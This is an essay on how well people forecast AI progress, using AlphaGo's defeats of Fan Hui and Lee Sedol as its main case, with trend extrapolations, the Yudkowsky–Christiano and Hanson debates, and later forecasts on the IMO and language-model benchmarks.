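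Jonathan Schaeffer said he would bet on the human. He compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy without much experience, and experience had counted for a lot in chess and checkers. Hajin Lee, secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50 percent chance of winning after hearing more about the program. AI researchers who spoke to the Future of Life Institute were less sure of the humans. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, noted that Lee was considerably stronger than Fan but could not confidently predict that human supremacy would last much longer. Bart Selman thought superhuman play was "quite likely" within reach.

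Lee was confident that he could win "at least this time", according to *Game over?* (2016). He thought AlphaGo had played slightly below his level in October and had not had time to improve, but said the result would be hard to guess in a year or two. In *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* on Life in 19x19, Kirby recalled an interview in which Lee put his chance of winning any one game at about 80 percent.

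Professional Go players who had analysed the Fan Hui games gave AlphaGo a lower chance of beating Lee Sedol, 5 to 10 percent per game, according to the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. The article is an interview with Chris Maddison, who had worked on AlphaGo and said that internal tests had given his team confidence.

The professionals' figure of 5 to 10 percent was probably too low even for the October program. DeepMind rated the version that beat Fan 232 points above him, and Kirby found Lee 480 points above Fan on a ratings website. The remaining gap of 248 points would give AlphaGo about one win in five games against Lee, which happens to match Lee's 80 percent. This calculation is rough because the 232-point gap rests on only ten games between Fan and AlphaGo, but 5 to 10 percent is closer to what Fan could have expected against Lee.

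Forecasting sites did not do much better. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) attracted 571 forecasters and closed with AlphaGo at 98 percent, but by then AlphaGo was leading 2–0. Before the match, a user asked a superforecaster, someone with an outstanding forecasting record, about a forecast that gave AlphaGo only an 8 percent chance. A reply, probably from the superforecaster, lowered the figure to 5 percent and ranked it among the most confident of about 50 current forecasts. The forecaster argued that Fan would be lucky to win one game in ten against Lee, yet had won two against AlphaGo.

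In the Life in 19x19 poll, 80 of 113 voters expected Lee to win and 23 expected AlphaGo to. The split before the match probably favored Lee even more, because some people apparently voted late. Uberdude (2016), in *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, congratulated seven people on predicting the exact score, but the poll now has 12 votes for it. A forum member also reported that somebody had just bet ten bitcoin, then about $4,000, on AlphaGo.

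The Fan Hui games were good evidence of how well AlphaGo played in October, but not of how fast it was improving, and many forecasters assumed that it was improving slowly. Kirby worked from the opinion that AlphaGo would be a "scary" opponent for Lee in two years. If that meant gaining 480 points in 24 months, AlphaGo would have gained about 100 since October, not nearly enough. Kirby admitted that this rested on many assumptions and that AlphaGo might already be the best player in the world. According to CNRS News, DeepMind's engineers accepted that the October program would have lost to Lee but maintained that the new one, which only they could test, was much stronger.

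Outsiders did have one clue in how much publicity Google sought for the match. In the discussion that followed Coulom's *Game Over* (2016), a post on the computer-go mailing list, Michael Markefka argued that Google would not have sought so much if it expected to lose.

Uncertainty about AlphaGo's progress should also have made people less confident about the match than about a single game. If AlphaGo had improved more than expected, it would be stronger in all five games, so the games weren't independent. If they had been, and AlphaGo had a 10 percent chance in each, it would win at least three out of five less than 1 percent of the time.

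### The match against Lee Sedol

AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1. It used about the same computing power as it had against Fan, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, so the improvement since October came mainly from the program itself.

- Game 1, 9 March: AlphaGo won. Maddison told the University of Toronto that the overwhelming feeling at the press conference was shock.
- Game 2, 10 March: AlphaGo won again. Its 37th move went against conventional Go wisdom, and Fan Hui called it strange but beautiful.
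- Game 3, 12 March: AlphaGo won and had secured the match. A professional player in Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) thought it had played almost perfectly over the three games.
- Game 4, 13 March: Lee won. Most observers saw his 78th move as the turning point, and AlphaGo had put the chance of anyone playing it at one in ten thousand.
- Game 5, 15 March: AlphaGo won.

After the first two games, some forecasters had shifted to favoring AlphaGo. On Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?*, they gave Lee a 25 percent chance of winning at least one. Lee won the fourth game, but that doesn't prove the forecast was bad, since events with a 25 percent chance happen about one time in four.

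### Coulom's reaction

Coulom announced the Fan Hui result to the computer-go mailing list on 27 January, under the subject line "Game Over". He congratulated DeepMind and wrote that he was proud of his student Aja Huang, by then joint first author of the *Nature* paper. He described the value network as the paper's most original idea and called it "extremely efficient".

Other programmers on the list were surprised by the same thing. Hideki Kato had once imagined a value network but had not thought anyone could train one in practice. Brian Sheppard, who wrote the Scrabble program Maven, had seen nothing that made him confident that judging the whole board could work inside MCTS. Coulom did not return to his ten-year estimate in the post. In a later forecast, made 15 months before the post, he had said that unbeatable programs might come very fast once somebody solved the playout problem.

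## Whether AlphaGo was ahead of trend, and what that implies for AI forecasts

On the day DeepMind announced Fan Hui's defeat, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote on Facebook that it was "a break of at least one decade faster than trend in computer Go". He counted the win as a sign that advanced AI might come soon, though he had not counted Deep Blue's win over Kasparov or robotic cars. He thought it suggested that human intelligence is less complicated than people assume and that current algorithms had found some of its basic ingredients. He also took it as evidence against the idea that progress always follows a smooth curve, with no sudden jumps from new insights.

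Yudkowsky attributed the ten-year figure to DeepMind's paper, but the abstract says only that people had thought the feat was at least a decade away. That is evidence of what people expected, and showing that AlphaGo was ahead of trend would require a measured trend.

### What the trend predicted

MIRI itself had published the best-known measurement, in which Grace concluded in 2013 that algorithms in the areas she studied tend to improve in small steps. Over several years, these steps add up to a fairly smooth curve.

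After AlphaGo's win, a commenter on the forum LessWrong used her data to work out what people could have predicted in June 2012. Zen was then 5 dan on KGS, and programs had been gaining about a stone a year for decades. The best player in the world was less than five stones stronger than Zen, because professional ranks are close together. At that rate, Zen should have caught up in about five years, around 2017, though the commenter allowed for an error of one or two stones.

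It is fairer to extrapolate from March 2014, when Coulom made his estimate. Crazy Stone had just beaten Yoda with a four-stone handicap. Improving by one stone a year, it would have reached even terms in the spring of 2018, two years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and six years before Coulom's date. Bostrom used the same rate but estimated a decade, probably because he counted each professional rank as a full year.

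The projected date is sensitive to both the size of the gap and the rate of improvement. At half a stone a year, a four-stone gap would close in 2022 and a five-stone gap in 2024. *Computers are very good at the game of Go*, a blog post from February 2012, reports that Zen rose from 1 dan in 2009 to 5 dan in 2012. At that rate, a four-stone gap would close in only three years.

The rate also depends on when the measurement starts. The table below uses the handicap wins from 2008 to 2014 to project when programs would have matched the top professionals if they had kept improving at their average rate since each starting date. The middle column uses only the number of handicap stones. The right-hand column also adjusts for the professional's rank, using the conversion in *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, where each professional rank is worth a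 third of a stone and a four-stone handicap is worth three and a half stones.

| Trend measured from | Stones only | Adjusted for the professional's rank |
|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | 2018 | 2018 |
| July 2010 | 2021 | 2017 |
| August 2011 | 2024 | 2018 |
| March 2012 | Never | Never |

Extrapolating only from the handicaps since August 2011 would have given ten years, the same as Coulom's forecast. That is probably a coincidence, but it shows that his number was not absurd. The adjusted column is better because the professional who lost in 2010 was a 4 dan and Yoda was a 9 dan. It gives 2017 or 2018 from any starting point before the programs stopped improving.

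The last row is a problem for the view that the trend was enough. In 2014 the most recent two years showed no progress, and Coulom knew why. The LessWrong commenter started from June 2012, just after a steep climb, and so didn't have to interpret the two flat years that followed. Forecasters in 2014 had to, but they could have pointed out that the Ing handicap had once stayed the same for three years and then fallen again. That is a decent reason to trust the long-run average, though it is much easier to find convincing now.

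Yudkowsky raised a different worry about hindsight in September 2021, in an online chat that he, Cotra and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, later published. Christiano had made much the same calculation as the LessWrong commenter. He complained that DeepMind's marketing had found an expert with a really bad forecast and that Yudkowsky was giving that forecast far too much weight. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had looked back and picked the unit that made AlphaGo look predictable. He thought that Elo was the obvious measure and that going from amateur 5 dan to professional 9 dan in four years was an enormous leap. He also doubted that programs had really been 5 dan in 2012. Christiano answered that by a stone he meant a fixed difference in Elo, and that the graph of past progress dated from before AlphaGo.

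Christiano was right to measure progress in stones, which Hearn was already using to make forecasts in 2009. But Yudkowsky had a point about Zen's rank, because Zen had earned it in very fast games and was about a stone weaker in slow ones. Correcting for this adds a year to an extrapolation from 2012 but doesn't change one that starts from the Yoda game.

### How far ahead AlphaGo was

The date of a win is a poor measure of a jump in strength, because the program may have been much stronger than it needed to be to win. The same conversion from professional to amateur ranks gives a rough estimate of the jump. Crazy Stone's win over Yoda puts it at about 5½ amateur dan in March 2014, so at a stone a year the trend reaches about 7 dan in October 2015. Fan Hui's professional 2 dan is equivalent to 6⅔ amateur dan. DeepMind rated AlphaGo about one stone above him, at 7⅔, so it was only slightly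 ahead of the trend.

By March 2016 the trend had reached 7½ dan. Lee was about two stones stronger than Fan, and a player who wins four games in five against Lee is about another stone stronger. That puts AlphaGo near 10 dan, more than two years ahead of the trend. It had gained around two stones in five months. These estimates rest on 15 games against two people and could easily be off by a stone.

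DeepMind's own ratings put the October program much higher, about five stones above Crazy Stone, which would have made it stronger than Lee. But DeepMind's engineers accepted that it would have lost to him. Ratings based on programs playing one another probably exaggerate differences in strength, a bias Christiano also mentioned.

AlphaGo then moved much further ahead of the trend. In October 2017 DeepMind published a version that had learned entirely by playing itself, and it won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten the world's top-ranked player in May, according to AI Impacts. Christiano estimated that this new version was about 3,200 Elo points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier trend of about 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five. After adjusting down for faster hardware and inflated ratings, he guessed that DeepMind was about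 ten years ahead, up from his initial guess of five or six.

Christiano and Yudkowsky gave nearly the same figure, about a decade, for different programs. Yudkowsky was writing about the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, for which a decade was far too much. It was about right for that program's successor 21 months later. Christiano thought DeepMind had beaten the best humans slightly ahead of schedule, but by a huge margin. I would put more weight on the margin than he first did, because a forecaster who had correctly predicted the date of the win from the trend would still have badly underestimated the progress that followed.

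### One company's insight

*Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (Yudkowsky, 2016), an essay from the week of the Lee match, focuses more on who made the progress than on dates. Yudkowsky had been arguing since 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson about whether a single small team could suddenly get far ahead of everyone else in AI. He thought AlphaGo supported his side because DeepMind had one big insight and overtook the whole field, without buying parts from the companies that sold Go programs and with little of their detailed tuning. AlphaGo went from beating Fan Hui to beating Lee Sedol in five months, and Yudkowsky joked that AI had been as good as the best human players for "a week in late January".

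Hanson replied that this was normal for software. A single firm often improves one product in a jump, though big jumps are rare. A nation's economy grows more steadily because it combines many products. An AI that could do nearly every job would need a range of abilities more like a nation's, while a Go program has about the range of an ordinary product. He asked Yudkowsky for a dataset of software projects in which AI programs made unusually large jumps across unusually wide areas.

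Hanson could therefore accept that AlphaGo was a leap and still deny that it was strong evidence about general AI. Calculations of playing strength in stones can't settle whether he was right. Yudkowsky's best answer was that the method was general, since DeepMind had used similar machine learning for a program that learned dozens of Atari games without being adapted to each one. But each copy of such a program still learned a single game, so this shows only that a general method can produce narrow programs quickly, which isn't enough to support Yudkowsky's argument.

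The insight was also more widely known than he suggested. In December 2014, Clark and Storkey had proposed combining a move-predicting network with tree search, and Facebook built such a program. Only DeepMind had the value network. In its tests, AlphaGo without the value network was about two dan stronger than Crazy Stone, and adding the value network gained about two more. Roughly half of AlphaGo's improvement over Crazy Stone on a single machine therefore came from a published idea.

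### Team, data and hardware

Between the two matches, Miles Brundage offered a third view, that AlphaGo was impressive but less sudden than the news coverage suggested. He knew of no rigorous effort to collect expert opinion on the future of computer Go, and wrote that claims of a far-off win were arguably based on cherry-picked, unscientific polls of experts. Before the announcement, he and others had said on Twitter that Coulom was too pessimistic. Yamashita's extrapolation was accurate to within a year.

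Brundage mainly argued that the old trend described small teams with modest computers. DeepMind had put 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo, against one or two on Facebook's program, and had run it on far more hardware than any earlier Go program had used. He thought comparing AlphaGo with Crazy Stone mixed up the record of what a hobbyist could do with the record of what a rich company could do. He suggested that if DeepMind had waited another 10 or 20 years, the same algorithms on newer machines might have gone from amateur to superhuman in a single step.

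His argument holds up better for people than for the hardware used during play. Spreading AlphaGo over many computers added only about one stone of strength, and even the weakest configuration DeepMind tested, at about 2,200 Elo, was more than a stone stronger than Crazy Stone. The human games gave DeepMind little advantage either, since Clark and Storkey had trained on games from the same server. Hardware mattered more in training. DeepMind needed 30 million self-play games to make the value network work, which an individual programmer could hardly have afforded.

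Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, ran into the same problem with his own forecasts. By extending a trend, he had given an 80 percent chance that the best median score on a set of Atari games would reach 300 to 500 percent of a human tester's by the end of 2017. He was right, as a system called Ape-X scored 434 percent. But Ape-X used a great deal of computing power, and the best result he knew of with resources like those of 2016 was 223 percent. A trend in performance partly reflects a trend in spending on computing, even if the forecaster hasn't considered it.

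Observers could have foreseen that Google might invest in computer Go, though not when or how much. IBM had paid for the machine that beat Kasparov, and Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, two months before Coulom gave his estimate. By December 2014 Google researchers had published a paper on Go, and within months Champandard's colleagues were discussing a concerted effort by Google.

A forecaster could have allowed for a serious attempt by a large company without predicting one. Suppose a forecaster in 2014 had given a one in four chance of such an attempt within two years, and a one in two chance that it would succeed. That makes a 12.5 percent chance of an early win from this source alone, about as much as "maybe ten years" implies for all sources together. The forecaster would still have thought an early win unlikely, but would have given it a much higher probability.

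### Forecasts that came too early

Unlike the Go forecasts, the most famous forecast about computers and games was too optimistic, by thirty years. In a talk in November 1957, Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. He also expected a computer to discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem by then.

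Simon had no trend to extend, because chess programs had barely begun to play, so his forecast is a poor guide to how well people forecast with decades of data. But it wasn't an isolated mistake. Luke Muehlhauser, reviewing past AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2016, placed the peak of optimism between 1956 and 1973, though he thought later writers had often exaggerated how extreme the best-known predictions were. After about 1973, few experts talked about human-level AI as something that might come soon, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. The audience that laughed in 2012 at the man who said less than ten years had learned the same lesson, and had perhaps become too skeptical.

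Some forecasts made since the 1970s have also been too optimistic. All four of the forecasts that Brundage scored as false for 2017 overestimated progress. For example, he had given a 70 percent chance of superhuman play at the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and a 60 percent chance that speech recognition would be essentially solved. He did best where he could extend a measured trend and worse where he relied on a few enthusiastic experts or on a sense that a field was "hot". His overall Brier score, the average squared error of his probabilities, was 0.22, which is better than the 0.25 he would have scored by saying 50 percent every time.

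### Forecasts that came too late

More recent forecasts have mostly erred the way Coulom's did. The clearest case came from the argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Christiano kept asking for a prediction on which they disagreed, and they settled on whether an AI would perform at gold-medal level by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

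In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and subject experts in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold level in July 2025, each solving five of the six problems.

| Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2.3 percent |
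| Subject experts in the tournament | 8.6 percent |
| Christiano | Under 8 percent |
| Yudkowsky | Over 16 percent |

None of these forecasters thought an AI was likely to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky's forecast was the best, and Christiano, who had been mostly right about the Go trend, was too confident that mathematics would take longer. But Yudkowsky gave the result only about twice the probability Christiano did, so it is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's general view. Christiano had said beforehand that he would treat it that way. The superforecasters' median date for a gold medal was 2035, ten years too late, which is about the same error as in the "ten years away" forecasts for Go.

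The institute also scored the tournament's forecasts on three tests of language models, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Across those and the Olympiad, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6 percent, and the superforecasters 9.7 percent. One surprise could be bad luck, but all four results beat expectations. The misses are not independent, though, because the same improvements in language models lay behind all of them.

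Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, found that forecasts from the following 18 months erred in the same direction. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), he concluded that superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two companies passed that figure by July. Todd had been more bullish than most, yet he had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94 percent by September.

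The ranking resembles the one for Go, where Hassabis was almost exactly right and outsiders were years late. Like Hassabis, company leaders have inside information, but they also have products to sell and investors to impress, so their forecasts might have been just as optimistic if progress had stalled. The superforecasters' poor record is harder to dismiss. They usually assume that things will change slowly, which works well in politics and economics but worked badly in a field where spending and computing power were growing several-fold.
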